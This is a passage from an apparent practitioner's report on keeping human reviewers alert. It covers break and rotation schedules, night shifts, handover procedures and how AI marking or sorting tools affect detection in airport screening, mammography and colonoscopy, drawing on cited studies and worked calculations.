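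However, the differences between screeners were observed in people on existing rotas, and the best screeners might not keep their advantage if they did nothing else and spent twice as long at the screen. Specialists would also have fewer colleagues able to relieve them, which could lead to longer spells of screening whenever someone was absent.

Research on job rotation in factories does not settle whether reviewers should rest or switch tasks. Employers there often move workers between jobs to spread physical strain or relieve monotony, and rotation can do both without improving fault detection. Much of the workplace research on breaks has a similar limitation because, as Schumann and colleagues point out, it typically relies on workers' own reports of their mood and fatigue. A reviewer may feel better after an hour on another task and still miss as many targets as before. Greater satisfaction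 may be worth having for its own sake, particularly if it keeps experienced reviewers from leaving, but a supervisor should not count it as improved detection.

Where image review is difficult and staff numbers allow it, a compromise seems better than either extreme. The airport would train a smaller group for the X-ray, choose its members by their results, and give each one or two simpler duties between turns at the X-ray. Cross-training everyone makes more sense at a small checkpoint, where one absence could otherwise close a lane.

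### Matching the activity to the work

Rest is the safer choice when targets are brief and the reviewer cannot control the pace, because this work most closely resembles the laboratory tasks. The evidence of decline is weaker for still images, so a different duty is easier to justify, preferably one away from screens. The table gives a starting point for each type of work.

| Review work | Activity between spells | Strength of evidence |
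|---|---|---|
| Live video, radar or other brief signals | Full rest away from the screen, with a fixed time to return | Moderate. Rest restored detection in laboratory experiments by Mackworth and by Helton and Russell, but McGarry and colleagues found no recovery after a six-minute break. |
| X-ray images of bags | A duty away from screens, or rest if none is available | Weak. Airports already do this, but the studies of screeners did not compare rest with other duties. |
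| Mammograms read at the reader's own pace | Breaks when the reader chooses | Weak to moderate. The records are very large, but readers were not assigned to different breaks. |
| Close inspection of parts for two hours or more, by day | Three minutes' rest after every 20 minutes | Weak. One study found gains, mainly in false alarms and speed. |
| Air traffic control, by day | About half an hour's rest for every two hours of work | Weak for detection. Terenzi and colleagues draw largely on studies of fatigue and accidents. |
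| Written messages or logs | Rest, or a practical duty with little reading | Very weak. This extends the idea of shared resources from tasks about positions to tasks about words. |

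## Scheduling shifts and handing over work

Short spells of monitoring cannot make up for lost sleep. Suppose a rested screener starts each spell with a hit rate of 90 percent and loses 0.05 percentage points a minute, roughly the rate for airport screeners under an ordinary load. She averages 89.5 percent over 20 minutes. If a bad night's sleep lowers her starting rate to 85 percent, she averages 84.5 percent, and relieving her every minute would raise that only to about 85 percent.

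A break can reverse the decline that comes from time on task, but it does little about sleepiness, which builds up the longer reviewers stay awake and over several nights of too little sleep. Their roughly 24-hour body clock also makes them less alert in the early hours of the morning, even if they slept well the day before.

Cohen, Wang and colleagues (2010) kept volunteers on a schedule of 32.85 hours awake followed by 10 hours in bed, which averages about 5.6 hours in bed a day and moved their sleep through every phase of the body clock. Despite the accumulated sleep loss, ten hours in bed consistently restored their performance on a vigilance task soon after waking. A break within a shift offers far less rest than that, and even ten hours in bed may not bring full recovery, since people who do well soon after waking may still tire faster later on.

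People who monitor overnight for a living also show large declines in attention. Narciso, Barela and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Shift Work on the Postural and Psychomotor Performance*, tested 20 technicians who record patients' sleep, before and after a 12-hour night shift. The technicians' average reaction time rose by 13 percent, but their lapses of attention rose by 425 percent. A reviewer's average reaction time can therefore look acceptable while they are missing whole moments of a live feed. The technicians did not do the same test around a day shift, so it is unclear how much of the decline came from working at night and how much from working for 12 hours.

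### Night work in the laboratory

Basner, Rubinstein and colleagues (2008) concluded in *Effects of Night Work, Sleep Loss and Time on Task* that night work and sleep loss make people less accurate at finding objects in cluttered images. They simulated a baggage search with more than 5,800 artificial X-ray images, divided into sets of 200, and put a gun or a knife in a quarter of the bags. According to *Night work, circadian rhythm, and cognitive performance*, by Riz à Porta, Michel and colleagues, volunteers on the simulated night shift missed no more weapons than on a regular shift, but they raised 16 percent more false alarms and responded faster.

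Hits and false alarms both rose during the study, which complicates the comparison. If the volunteers were becoming more willing to report weapons anyway, a night late in the study would show fewer misses and more false alarms than a day early on, unless the analysis allowed for the trend. Weapons were also far more common than at a real checkpoint, and none of the volunteers were professional screeners.

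Sleep loss can sharply reduce hits in a different kind of task. In *Sleep Deprivation Impairs Object-Selective Attention*, 23 volunteers watched for pictures of faces or houses. Their hit rate was 91 percent when rested and 75 percent after sleep deprivation, while the false alarm rate stayed between 4 and 5 percent. These averages imply that d′ fell from about 3.1 to 2.3, so the volunteers had not simply become more cautious. They typically responded within 0.6 seconds, and a brief lapse probably does more harm at that pace than in a search that lasts several seconds.

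Santhi, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Acute Sleep Deprivation and Circadian Misalignment*, simulated a change from day shifts to nights. Volunteers worked four day shifts, had a free day and then worked three nights from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. In the easier of two search tasks, they looked for a red vertical bar among green vertical and red horizontal ones, and in the harder one, for a 5 among mirror-image 2s. Discriminability was lower at night in both tasks, and in the harder one it was lowest on the first night. The volunteers also spent less time on each extra item in the display, so they were searching faster and less accurately.

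The first night shift is difficult partly because people usually start it after a normal day. Santhi and colleagues put the typical time awake at about 16 hours when the shift starts, which makes 24 hours by the end. They note that a nap beforehand can reduce the effects, though many shift workers cannot or do not take one. A supervisor who can't avoid night work could at least keep the day before a first night free and encourage reviewers to sleep in the afternoon.

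### Night and early shifts at an airport

Experienced screeners seem to cope better. Riz à Porta and colleagues analysed decisions by 1,437 screeners at a European airport on 82,251 planted items and nearly four million ordinary bags. Night shifts started between midnight and 3 a.m., early shifts between 3 and 6 a.m., and standard morning shifts between 6 and 8 a.m. Screeners found about 95 percent of the planted items, with no significant difference between shifts. Their false alarm rate averaged 14 percent. It was 0.31 percentage points higher on night shifts than on standard shifts, and 0.45 points higher on early shifts.

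Riz à Porta and colleagues compared different shifts during the same hour so that they wouldn't mistake easier bags for greater alertness. At 7 a.m., for example, a screener who started at 2 a.m. has been awake longer than one who started at 4 a.m., but both are looking at the same passengers' luggage. Only speed followed the expected rhythm. Screeners were slow soon after waking, then faster, then slower again in the dip that usually comes eight or nine hours after waking. Most of these differences were smaller than 0.3 seconds, and screeners took an average of 8.1 seconds per image.

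The hit rates are fairly strong evidence against a large loss at this airport. Detecting a fall from 95 to 94 percent would take about 5,000 planted items from night shifts, according to the formula in the section on measurement, and that is only 6 percent of all the planted items. A fall of several points would have been visible unless night shifts contributed very few of the items.

Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that night shifts pose no security risk, but the result may not apply to other night work. A shift that begins at 2 a.m. allows some sleep the evening before, whereas a shift from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. often follows a full day awake. The airport also took screeners' preferences into account, so people who cope badly with nights may have worked fewer of them. All screeners changed position after about 20 minutes, so the study cannot show whether longer spells are safe at night.

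A supervisor should also count very early starts as night work. False alarms were no less common on shifts starting between 3 and 6 a.m. than on those starting after midnight, and people on both shifts tend to have short or broken sleep. A rota that avoids nights by starting everyone at 4 a.m. may therefore help little.

### Which way and how fast to rotate shifts

Forward rotation moves people to later shifts, from mornings to evenings to nights, and backward rotation moves them to earlier ones. The direction affects how much time they have to sleep between shifts. With eight-hour shifts, someone who finishes a morning shift at 2 p.m. and moves forward to evenings has 24 hours off before starting at 2 p.m. the next day. Someone who finishes an evening shift at 10 p.m. and moves backward to mornings may have only eight hours to travel, eat and sleep before starting at 6 a.m. Riz à Porta and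 colleagues report that many studies recommend forward rotation for better performance, sleep and health.

Some air traffic controllers work a fast backward rotation called the 2-2-1, with two afternoon shifts, two morning shifts and a night shift. If the afternoons start at 2 p.m. and the mornings at 6 a.m., a controller can work 40 hours between Monday afternoon and 6 a.m. on Friday, then have 80 hours off. The long break presumably makes the pattern attractive, but controllers lose sleep. In one study that Terenzi and colleagues describe, they slept for about eight hours before afternoon shifts, five before morning shifts and 2.4 before the night shift. Earlier studies found about 3.5 hours of sleep before the night shift. In another fast rotation with early starts but no night shift, sleep fell only to six hours.

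A minimum gap between shifts is a useful rule, but it does not guarantee enough sleep. Terenzi and colleagues define a quick return as a gap of less than 11 hours, and they cite a review that found people slept for 6.5 hours or less after one. Sleep also depends on when the gap begins. Train drivers with 12 hours off slept for 7.9 hours if the gap began between 8 and 10 p.m., but for only 3.1 hours if it began between 8 and 10 a.m. A reviewer who has 12 hours off after a night shift may therefore return exhausted, even if the gap meets the minimum.

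The best speed of rotation is less clear. With slow rotation, people keep the same hours for a week or more, which gives the body clock time to adjust. With fast rotation, they change hours every few days, so the body clock adjusts little, but they work fewer nights in a row. Evidence on accidents favours fewer nights in a row. Terenzi and colleagues report pooled results from seven studies in which the risk of an incident was 6 percent higher on the second night than on the first, 17 percent higher on the third and 36 percent higher on the fourth. Over four day shifts, the increases were 2, 7 and 17 percent, so part of the rise comes from working several shifts in a row.

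On these figures, the average risk over four consecutive nights is about 15 percent higher than on a first night. If the four nights are split into two pairs, and the risk returns to its starting level after the days off, the average is 3 percent higher. But splitting the nights doubles the number of first nights, when Santhi and colleagues found the poorest discriminability in the harder search. In the 2-2-1 pattern, every night shift is a first night and follows the shortest sleep of the week.

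The two findings may differ because of how people slept. Santhi and colleagues gave their volunteers eight hours for sleep between night shifts, but people at home with children or daytime commitments often get less. Their lost sleep can build up from night to night and outweigh any adjustment of the body clock. The findings also concern different outcomes, incidents and missed targets. A nurse may injure herself or a controller may have a near miss for reasons that have little to do with searching an image, so accident figures can guide efforts to protect staff but don't measure detection.

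Terenzi and colleagues suggest shifts of 7 to 10 hours, avoiding consecutive nights where possible, and longer and more frequent breaks at night. They also cite evidence for at least two days off after a run of shifts, because people did not recover fully with one day off, even after working only three days. They do not recommend a single schedule, and the ten European air traffic services in a 2006 comparison had no common one. For a reviewing post, a forward rotation with no more than two or three nights in a row seems a reasonable compromise. The airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied had a legal maximum of three consecutive nights, followed by 48 hours off.

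A nap during a night shift can help, but it requires longer cover than an ordinary break. In a New Zealand field study that Terenzi and colleagues describe, controllers were given 40 minutes to nap and slept for about 20. Their performance improved, but the improvement didn't last for the rest of the shift. In an American simulation, a two-hour nap helped more than a 45-minute one. People can be groggy just after waking (sleep inertia), and one recommendation is to wait 20 to 30 minutes before giving them demanding work. A 40-minute nap may therefore take a reviewer away from her post for up to 70 minutes.

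### Full days and half days in colonoscopy

Studies of colonoscopy can test a much slower rotation, in which a new doctor takes over at midday. The doctor passes a camera through the patient's bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Researchers usually measure the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one. They can't calculate a hit rate, because nobody knows how many patients had an adenoma that the doctor missed. The detection rate also depends on the patients, so it may change during the day because different patients come at different times.

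*Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of 4,665 patients in which doctors who worked all day found adenomas in 26.1 percent of patients in the morning and 21.0 percent in the afternoon. Among doctors who worked only half a day, the rate was 26.6 percent in the morning and 27.6 percent in the afternoon. The published odds ratios imply that the change from morning to afternoon differed significantly between the two groups (p is about 0.03), which is better evidence than a significant fall in one group and none in the other. However, the study did not assign doctors to schedules at random, so those who worked full days may have differed in other ways.

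Lurix, Hernandez and colleagues (2012), in *Adenoma detection rate is not influenced by full-day blocks*, found no such advantage at another hospital. In the afternoon, doctors working a full day found adenomas in 35 percent of patients, and those working only the afternoon found them in 32 percent. But the comparison included only 937 afternoon patients, and the confidence interval allows for a true rate about five points lower for the full-day doctors. The result therefore doesn't rule out a loss as large as the one in the other study.

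Pooling the studies has not resolved the disagreement. A 2018 meta-analysis of 16 studies with 38,063 patients found no significant change in the detection rate over the day when doctors worked half-day blocks, but a rate about 15 percent lower in the afternoon when they worked full days. Another analysis of 13 studies found no significant afternoon decline even for doctors who worked all day.

*Endoscopist Fatigue Estimates and Colonoscopic Adenoma Detection in a Large Community-Based Setting* (Lee, Jensen and colleagues, 2017) covered 76,445 colonoscopies by 126 doctors, more data than either meta-analysis. The odds of detecting an adenoma were about the same in the afternoon as in the morning (odds ratio 0.99, 95 percent confidence interval 0.96 to 1.03). At a detection rate of 30 percent, this rules out an afternoon fall of more than about one percentage point. The number of procedures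 a doctor had already done that day made no difference either.

The doctors in that study did a median of six procedures a day, and a decline may appear only on days with more. Marcondes, Gourevitch and colleagues (2018), in *Adenoma Detection Rate Falls at the End of the Day*, analysed 86,624 colonoscopies. The detection rate was about 30 percent for the first eight patients of the day and 27.2 percent from the ninth onwards. Doctors examine the bowel while withdrawing the camera, and the time they spent doing this also fell, from 11.6 minutes for the first patient to 9.6 for the ninth. Marcondes and colleagues suspect that doctors were rushing rather than tired. If so, bringing in a rested doctor would help only if she also had enough time for each patient.

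The decline may also begin well before midday. Lu and colleagues report that doctors working without AI found adenomas in 13.7 percent of patients seen early in a half-day and 5.7 percent of those seen late in it. The article's abstract mistakenly reverses this result. With AI assistance, the gap disappeared. Changing doctors at lunchtime would be too late to prevent a fall during the morning. However, the size of the fall is uncertain because the unassisted group included only 64 patients with adenomas. In Montreal, by contrast, *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* reports a steady detection rate of about 40 percent through the day for doctors working without AI.

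Some hospitals have added evening colonoscopy sessions without an obvious loss in performance. Subramanian (2015), in *Colonoscopy performance is stable during an extended working day*, reached that conclusion for a unit that moved to three sessions a day. *Colonoscopic polyp detection rate is stable throughout the workday* covers 2,576 procedures, but only 290 took place in the evening. The evening patients were younger than the morning patients (average age 58 versus 65), and trainees took part in more of their procedures (18 percent versus 5.5 percent), so a fair comparison has to adjust for both differences.

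The case for half-day blocks is therefore strongest for doctors with nine or more patients a day, but the first remedy to try for them is fewer patients or longer appointments. The largest study suggests that half-day blocks would change little for doctors with about six patients a day.

### What a handover costs

Changing doctors between patients is simple because each colonoscopy is a separate piece of work. The same is true of most X-ray images of bags and most mammograms. A supervisor can check whether items are independent by asking whether a reviewer could decide on the current one without having seen any others. If so, the outgoing reviewer can finish her item and leave. She needs to tell her replacement only about things that affect every later item, such as a fault in the scanner or a new security alert.

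In other monitoring work, reviewers need to know what happened earlier to judge what they are seeing now. Suppose a camera operator at a railway station sees a man put down a rucksack beside a pillar and walk towards the ticket machines. She plans to check whether he comes back. If a colleague relieves her a minute later and she doesn't mention the rucksack, he may miss the threat even if he is more alert than she was, because he didn't see the man leave it there.

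Even when items are independent of each other, a new reviewer may need a few minutes to reach full performance. In the laboratory test of hour-long screening, the screeners' discriminability rose slightly after the first 20 minutes, and mammogram readers are slower and call back more women for further tests just after a break. The airport field studies show no sign that hit rates start low and then improve, but their models would have hidden a dip in the first two or three minutes. A supervisor can check for such a dip by comparing the hit rate on planted items in those minutes with the rate in the next few.

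A simple calculation shows how such a dip should affect the length of a spell. Suppose that an incoming reviewer's hit rate is k percentage points lower than normal for her first w minutes, and that hits also decline by r points a minute as she tires. Averaged over a spell of T minutes, the total loss is

rT/2 + kw/T

The first term grows with longer spells and the second shrinks. The total is lowest when

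T = √(2kw / r)

The table applies this to some invented handover losses.

| Decline per minute | Loss after each handover | Best length of spell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 points | 5 points for 2 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 0.05 points | 5 points for 8 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 0.2 points | 5 points for 2 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 0.2 points | 5 points for 8 minutes | 20 minutes |

The exact length of a spell matters less than it may seem from the table. In the first row, extending the spell from 20 to 30 minutes raises the average loss by less than 0.1 points. The calculation also assumes that every break fully restores the reviewer, which is doubtful late in a shift.

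The worst mistake when handing over a live feed is to leave the screen unwatched. If a reviewer normally finds 90 percent of targets, half a minute with nobody watching loses more detections than eight minutes of watching at five percentage points below that rate (90 × 0.5 = 45, compared with 5 × 8 = 40). The incoming reviewer should therefore arrive before the outgoing one stops watching. A three-minute overlap every 30 minutes takes about 10 percent more staff time, and the same overlap every hour takes 5 percent more.

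People sometimes argue for longer shifts because they require fewer handovers, which Terenzi and colleagues note that people in several kinds of work consider risky. At a post that runs day and night, 12-hour shifts cut shift changes from three a day to two. But if reviewers relieve each other every 20 minutes, the post changes hands 72 times a day with either shift length. Shift changes may be riskier than other handovers because the whole team leaves and takes its knowledge of the day with it, but a better briefing can make up for that. Longer shifts may also increase the risk of incidents. One review that Terenzi and colleagues cite estimated that the risk is twice as high in 12-hour shifts as in eight-hour ones.

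### A handover for work that carries over

The following procedure suits live video, radar and other work where earlier events affect the meaning of later ones. It is inferred from the problems above, so a supervisor should try it at her own post before relying on it.

1. The incoming reviewer arrives two or three minutes early and reads the log of open items. If something urgent is happening, the change waits until it is over or until the supervisor takes charge of it.
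2. She watches the feed alongside her colleague, who remains responsible for it. One of them keeps her eyes on the screen whenever the other is talking or reading.
3. The outgoing reviewer goes through each open item. She describes what she saw and when, what she has checked, what she has not checked, and what needs to happen next.
4. She mentions anything that changes how to read the display, such as a broken camera, a new alert or an area that nobody has looked at for some time.
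5. The incoming reviewer repeats the open items in her own words and asks about anything unclear. She then says that she has the post, and both record the time.
6. The outgoing reviewer stays within reach for a few minutes in case a question comes up, then takes her full break.

In the third step, the briefing should begin with what the outgoing reviewer saw and leave her interpretation until last, because a reviewer who first hears that a rucksack is "probably nothing" may not look at it again. The handover can then also serve as a second check, since a fresh reviewer who starts from the observations may notice something her colleague dismissed.

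The log should be short enough to read in a minute. Reviewers who have to write down everything they see will spend time looking away from the feed, and an important open item will be hard to find among the closed ones. Each entry needs only a time, a place, an observation and the next action, and the reviewer should strike it out once the matter is settled.

The supervisor can test the handover procedure by planting events that begin shortly before a handover and need action shortly after it. If reviewers miss these more often than the same kind of event in the middle of a spell, the briefing is losing information or the incoming reviewer needs a longer overlap.

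When several reviewers watch the same feed or neighbouring ones, they should change shifts one at a time. With four reviewers on 40-minute shifts, one can leave every ten minutes, so each replacement joins three people who know what has been happening.

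## Rotation when AI helps reviewers find targets

A time limit based on unaided work may not suit reviewers who use AI, because the software can change how fast they work, how often they come across a target and how carefully they search. Marking software draws a box around anything suspicious in an image. Sorting software checks items before people see them and either hides those that look safe or labels them as probably normal. Other software monitors the reviewer's technique and can, for example, warn a doctor that she is withdrawing the camera too fast during a colonoscopy.

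### Marks, alarms and the pace of work

Marking doesn't change the prevalence, because every item still reaches the reviewer, but it tends to raise the task load. In a Singapore study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, junior residents took an average of 70 seconds per mammogram without AI and 50 seconds with it, while the average for consultants fell from 81 seconds to 70. A junior resident would get through about 40 percent more mammograms in a half-hour spell. In the airport studies, detection declined faster when the load was high.

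The readers saved more time on images without cancer (18 seconds on average) than on images with it (11 seconds). Skimming every unmarked image would produce this pattern, but so would sensibly using the software to settle minor doubts, so reading times alone are not enough to determine which the readers did.

Whether reviewers act on a mark depends partly on how often the marks are right. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), a newsletter on airport security research, cites several studies in which people followed automated alarms more often as the share of true alarms rose. This share is the positive predictive value (PPV). If P is the prevalence, a is the software's hit rate and f is its false alarm rate,

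PPV = aP / [aP + f(1 − P)]

Suppose the software marks 90 percent of targets and 10 percent of harmless items. If 30 percent of items contain a target, 79 percent of the marks are right. If only 2 percent of items do, 16 percent of the marks are right. Reviewers may therefore trust the software in an experiment where targets are common but find it annoying at a real checkpoint, where targets are rare.

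A reviewer who has checked dozens of false alarms may start to dismiss the AI's marks while still assuming that an unmarked bag is safe. A supervisor should keep separate counts of the marked and unmarked targets that the reviewer misses. If she misses more marked targets as a spell goes on, this suggests that she is tired of the alarms, while a rise in missed unmarked targets suggests that she has stopped searching for herself.

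Technique monitoring also leaves the prevalence of targets unchanged, and it may lower the task load if the warnings slow reviewers down. The software doesn't indicate whether a target is present, so reviewers have less reason to rely on it instead of searching themselves. They might still take a lack of warnings as proof that they have searched well.

### How sorting changes the work

When AI sorts items first, reviewers see fewer of them, and a larger share contain targets. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, simulated a subway checkpoint where 30 percent of the bags contained a forbidden item. In one condition, the software hid every image it judged safe. When its judgements were right 90 percent of the time, a screener would see 34 of every 100 images, and 27 of those (79 percent) would contain a target. The software would hide the other three targets.

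Real targets are usually much rarer. The table shows what the same software would do with 1,000 items at a prevalence of 2 percent.

| Pile | Items | Targets | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsorted | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| Flagged by the software | 116 | 18 | 15.5% |
| Cleared by the software | 884 | 2 | 0.2% |

A reviewer who sees only the flagged pile should miss a smaller share of its targets, because people find targets more reliably when they are common. But she can't find the two that the software cleared. If her hit rate is h₁ on unsorted items and h₂ on flagged ones, sorting increases the number of targets found only when

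a × h₂ > h₁

Suppose a reviewer's hit rate rises from 85 percent on unsorted items to 95 percent on flagged ones. The software must then flag at least 89.5 percent of the targets for her to find as many as before. Her hit rate may rise by less than 10 points, because the harmless items that the software flags are probably harder to tell from targets than the average bag.

If someone also checks the cleared pile, one in every 442 items will be a target. This task is more like Mackworth's clock than ordinary screening is, except that the reviewer can set the pace. Checking a random sample in short spells seems a better use of staff than assigning one person to the whole pile.

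In German breast screening, software labelled some mammogram examinations as normal, but readers still looked at them. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that the software labelled 56.7 percent of examinations this way. Readers spent an average of 39 seconds on these and 67 seconds on the rest. This difference does not measure how much the label reduced their care, because they would presumably have read clearly normal mammograms faster even without it, and the researchers could not time readers who worked without AI.

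The researchers also calculated that if nobody had read the examinations labelled normal, the cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7 percent higher than without AI (95 percent confidence interval, 4.9 to 29.9 percent). Based on average reading times, skipping those examinations would remove 57 percent of the cases but only 43 percent of the reading time, because easy cases take less time to read.

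A limit on the number of cases would therefore allow longer sessions after sorting. At the German reading speeds, 200 mixed cases take about 2.8 hours and 200 harder ones about 3.7 hours. Readers would also lose the easy cases that may have given them a brief rest between difficult decisions. The English evidence for allowing 200 women in a row comes from unsorted lists, so it does not justify the same limit for sorted ones.

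Some programmes may go further and replace one of the two readers with AI. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* estimates that this would halve the time Norwegian radiologists spend on screening mammograms but have only a low to moderate effect on their total workload. A lapse by the remaining reader would matter more, unless the software made different mistakes. They are more likely to make the same mistakes if she sees the software's result before she decides.

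Research on AI in mammography has mostly measured overall detection and reading time. No published study seems to have followed AI-assisted readers through a session to find out whether they miss more cancers near the end.

### Moving people between sorted piles

If reviewers alternated between piles of flagged and cleared items every 20 minutes, their work would be more varied, but they would spend much of each turn using a response criterion that suited the previous pile. The screeners in Buser's experiment took about 20 minutes to adjust their criterion to the prevalence of targets, and she cites earlier work in which just telling people the prevalence did not produce the adjustment.

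The order in which a reviewer switches piles matters. A reviewer who moves from the flagged pile to the cleared one is too ready to report targets, which mainly causes extra false alarms. A reviewer who moves from the cleared pile to the flagged one is too strict and misses more targets, and the flagged pile contains nearly all the targets that anyone can still find. For example, a reviewer with a d′ of 2.56 finds 90 percent of targets when her criterion (c) is 0, but only 78 percent when it is 0.5. It seems safer to keep each person on one pile for a whole shift. If that is impractical, reviewers could spend a few minutes before each turn on the flagged pile practicing with images in which targets are as common as they are in that pile.

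### The first experiments on automation complacency

Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little because it is usually right. The founding experiments, from the early 1990s, concerned aircraft cockpits. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, asked 24 adults to steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel by hand while a computer watched four gauges. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten minutes. The computer corrected most of them, and when it missed one, the person had ten seconds to notice and press a key.

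For half of the people, the computer missed the same number of faults in every ten-minute block, either two or seven. For the others, the number alternated between two and seven. Both groups began by catching a similar share of the missed faults, but from the second block onwards the alternating group caught significantly more. After 40 minutes that group was catching more than 80 percent, while the constant group's share stayed low. Within the constant group, it made no significant difference whether the computer missed two faults or seven. In the last 20 minutes the computer stopped correcting faults altogether, and the constant group improved but never caught up with the alternating group.

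Parasuraman and colleagues think that people who see a machine perform the same way each time form a fixed view of it early and stop looking for evidence against that view. But the experimenters had also told all participants to concentrate on steering and fuel because the computer would handle the gauges, so participants may have neglected the gauges partly because they were following instructions.

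Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with 40 people in all. People watched gauges with a computer's help while doing other tasks. After about 20 minutes, they were much worse at catching the computer's misses if its reliability was constant than if it varied. When they had only the gauges to watch, they caught the misses very efficiently in both cases. This suggests that a supervisor should not give an AI-assisted reviewer a second job to fill the time the software saves.

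A decline that appears after 20 minutes may need a different remedy from an ordinary vigilance decrement, even though the two look alike. A rested colleague who trusts the software just as much will tend to overlook the same items. Rotation therefore helps only if the new reviewer checks the software more carefully, which the cockpit experiments did not test. The computer in those experiments also failed at least twice every ten minutes. The researchers suspected that complacency could do serious harm with a system that was right at least 99 percent of the time, because people would hardly ever see it fail.

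In more recent experiments with X-ray images, people relied on software without combining its advice well with their own judgement. In *Measuring the efficiency of automation aided performance*, people searched bags for knives, with and without an aid that was right 93 percent of the time. Over three experiments, their results came closest to the least efficient model the researchers considered, in which people defer to the aid's diagnosis.

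In Zhou's experiment, people who saw a simple "danger" or "safe" message reached a d′ about 70 percent above the software's own when the software was right 70 percent of the time, but only 11 percent above it when the software was right 90 percent of the time. With a four-level message that also expressed doubt, people paired with the best software did worse than the software would have alone (a d′ of 1.87 compared with 2.56). There were only six students at each level of reliability, and the paper describes recruiting 21 people, excluding one and analysing 18. The figures are too uncertain to use in planning, but they illustrate how little a reviewer may add to good software.

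*The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024) argues that hospitals cannot rely on doctors' vigilance to catch AI errors. A supervisor can test whether this applies to her own reviewers by planting some targets that the software is known to miss. If she plants only targets that the software marks, a reviewer who follows every mark will get a perfect score without searching.

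### An experiment on breaks and an automated aid

In *Work design for airport security officers*, Chavaillaz, Sauer and colleagues (2019) varied the break schedule and the use of an automated aid. Seventy-two students spent an hour judging whether greyscale X-ray images of cabin bags contained a gun or a knife. Some took two ten-minute breaks, others took two five-minute breaks, and the rest could pause whenever they liked. Buser and colleagues add that the fixed breaks came every 20 minutes and that the students were novices.

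Half of the students also had an adaptable aid, meaning that they could change its setting themselves. It could give no help, show that a bag might contain a threat, or show where the threat might be.

Students performed similarly under the different break schedules. The aid did not improve detection either, but students who had it showed a "less positive response bias" than those without it. If this bias is the usual criterion measure, where positive values mean a tendency to clear bags, the aid made students more willing to report a threat.

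The experiment varied both the aid and the break schedule, so it could in principle show whether an aid changes the effect of a schedule. For instance, students without an aid might need fixed breaks, while those with one might not. The experiment found no overall difference between the schedules, but this does not answer the question, because one schedule could work better than the other with an aid and worse without one, and the two effects could cancel out.

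The groups were also too small to detect any but a very large effect of this kind. If the students were divided evenly, there were n = 12 for each combination of schedule and aid. The smallest interaction that the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting, for any two schedules, is then approximately

2.8 × SD × √(4 / n)

where SD is the standard deviation of performance between people. With an SD of 7.5 percentage points, roughly that of the hit rates in the airport trial of long spells, the aid would have had to change the effect of a schedule by about 12 points. Even a simple difference between two schedules would have had to be about six points.

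All three schedules allowed breaks, so the experiment did not test working for an hour without one. Students who could choose their own setting may also have left the aid off some of the time. An hour is also too short to develop the kind of trust that builds up over months. *Expertise, automation and trust in X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) reports that trust in an aid was associated with how useful people found it. Professional screeners might find the same aid less useful than novices do, and so use it differently.

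The results are a reason to question whether breaks must follow one exact pattern, but they do not show that AI allows longer spells or requires shorter ones.

### Does AI keep detection steady in colonoscopy?

Colonoscopy offers more realistic evidence because researchers have compared AI-assisted and unassisted doctors at different times of day. The table gives early and late adenoma detection rates from three places. In Wuhan, "early" and "late" mean the earlier and later hours of each half-day. In Montreal, they mean a doctor's first three procedures and the fourth to seventh, and in Denmark they mean before and after noon.

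| Place and type of assistance | Patients | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan, none | 620 | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| Wuhan, marking only | 268 | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Wuhan, technique monitoring only | 624 | 19.5% | 20.0% |
| Wuhan, both | 268 | 27.8% | 35.4% |
| Montreal, none | 820 | 39.4% | 40.9% |
| Montreal, marking | 880 | 49.9% | 39.9% |
| Denmark, none | 395 | 46.7% | 46.3% |
| Denmark, marking | 399 | 57.7% | 61.9% |

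Lu and colleagues pooled two randomised trials from Wuhan and found that detection with any kind of AI was almost the same early (22.95 percent) and late (22.06 percent). They concluded that AI could overcome the decline. But their AI group combined software that marks polyps (growths that include adenomas) with software that monitors how the doctor withdraws the camera, and the two had very different results.

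With marking alone, detection fell by more than ten percentage points. The fall was not statistically significant (P = .08), but this group was less than half the size of the unassisted one. With marking, the odds of finding an adenoma were 1.97 times as high early in the day as late; without AI, they were 2.4 times as high. Judging by the published confidence intervals, these two declines do not differ significantly (p is about 0.7). Marking raised detection throughout the day but did not clearly slow its decline.

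The steadiness came largely from the groups with technique monitoring. The odds ratio for early compared with late patients was 2.42 without AI and 0.92 with technique monitoring alone, a significant difference in trend (p ≈ 0.01). Hurried examinations followed a similar pattern. The published counts imply that without AI, doctors spent less than six minutes withdrawing the camera in 47 percent of early patients and 57 percent of late ones, compared with 19 percent of both early and late patients in the combined AI group.

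Detection still fell from 17.5 to 7.1 percent among unassisted examinations with a withdrawal of at least six minutes, so hurrying does not explain all of the decline. Doctors may have moved the camera too fast past some parts of the bowel even when the total time was long enough, or looked less carefully at the screen. A warning during the examination could help with either problem, much as feedback and a telephone call helped Mackworth's observers.

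In the Wuhan data, only 15 patients in the late unassisted group and 15 in the late marking group had an adenoma detected. The trials randomly assigned patients to AI or no AI but not to a time of day, and 37 percent of late patients had come for a diagnosis, compared with 27 percent of early ones. The groups with marking came only from the second trial, which had four doctors, while the unassisted group and the group with technique monitoring alone came from both trials. Differences between doctors may therefore explain some of the difference between types of AI.

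A Montreal study found the opposite. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports that marking software raised detection by about ten points in a doctor's first three procedures and made no difference after that. The researchers suggest that doctors grew tired of the alerts, but they inferred this from the detection rates and do not report how often doctors ignored a mark.

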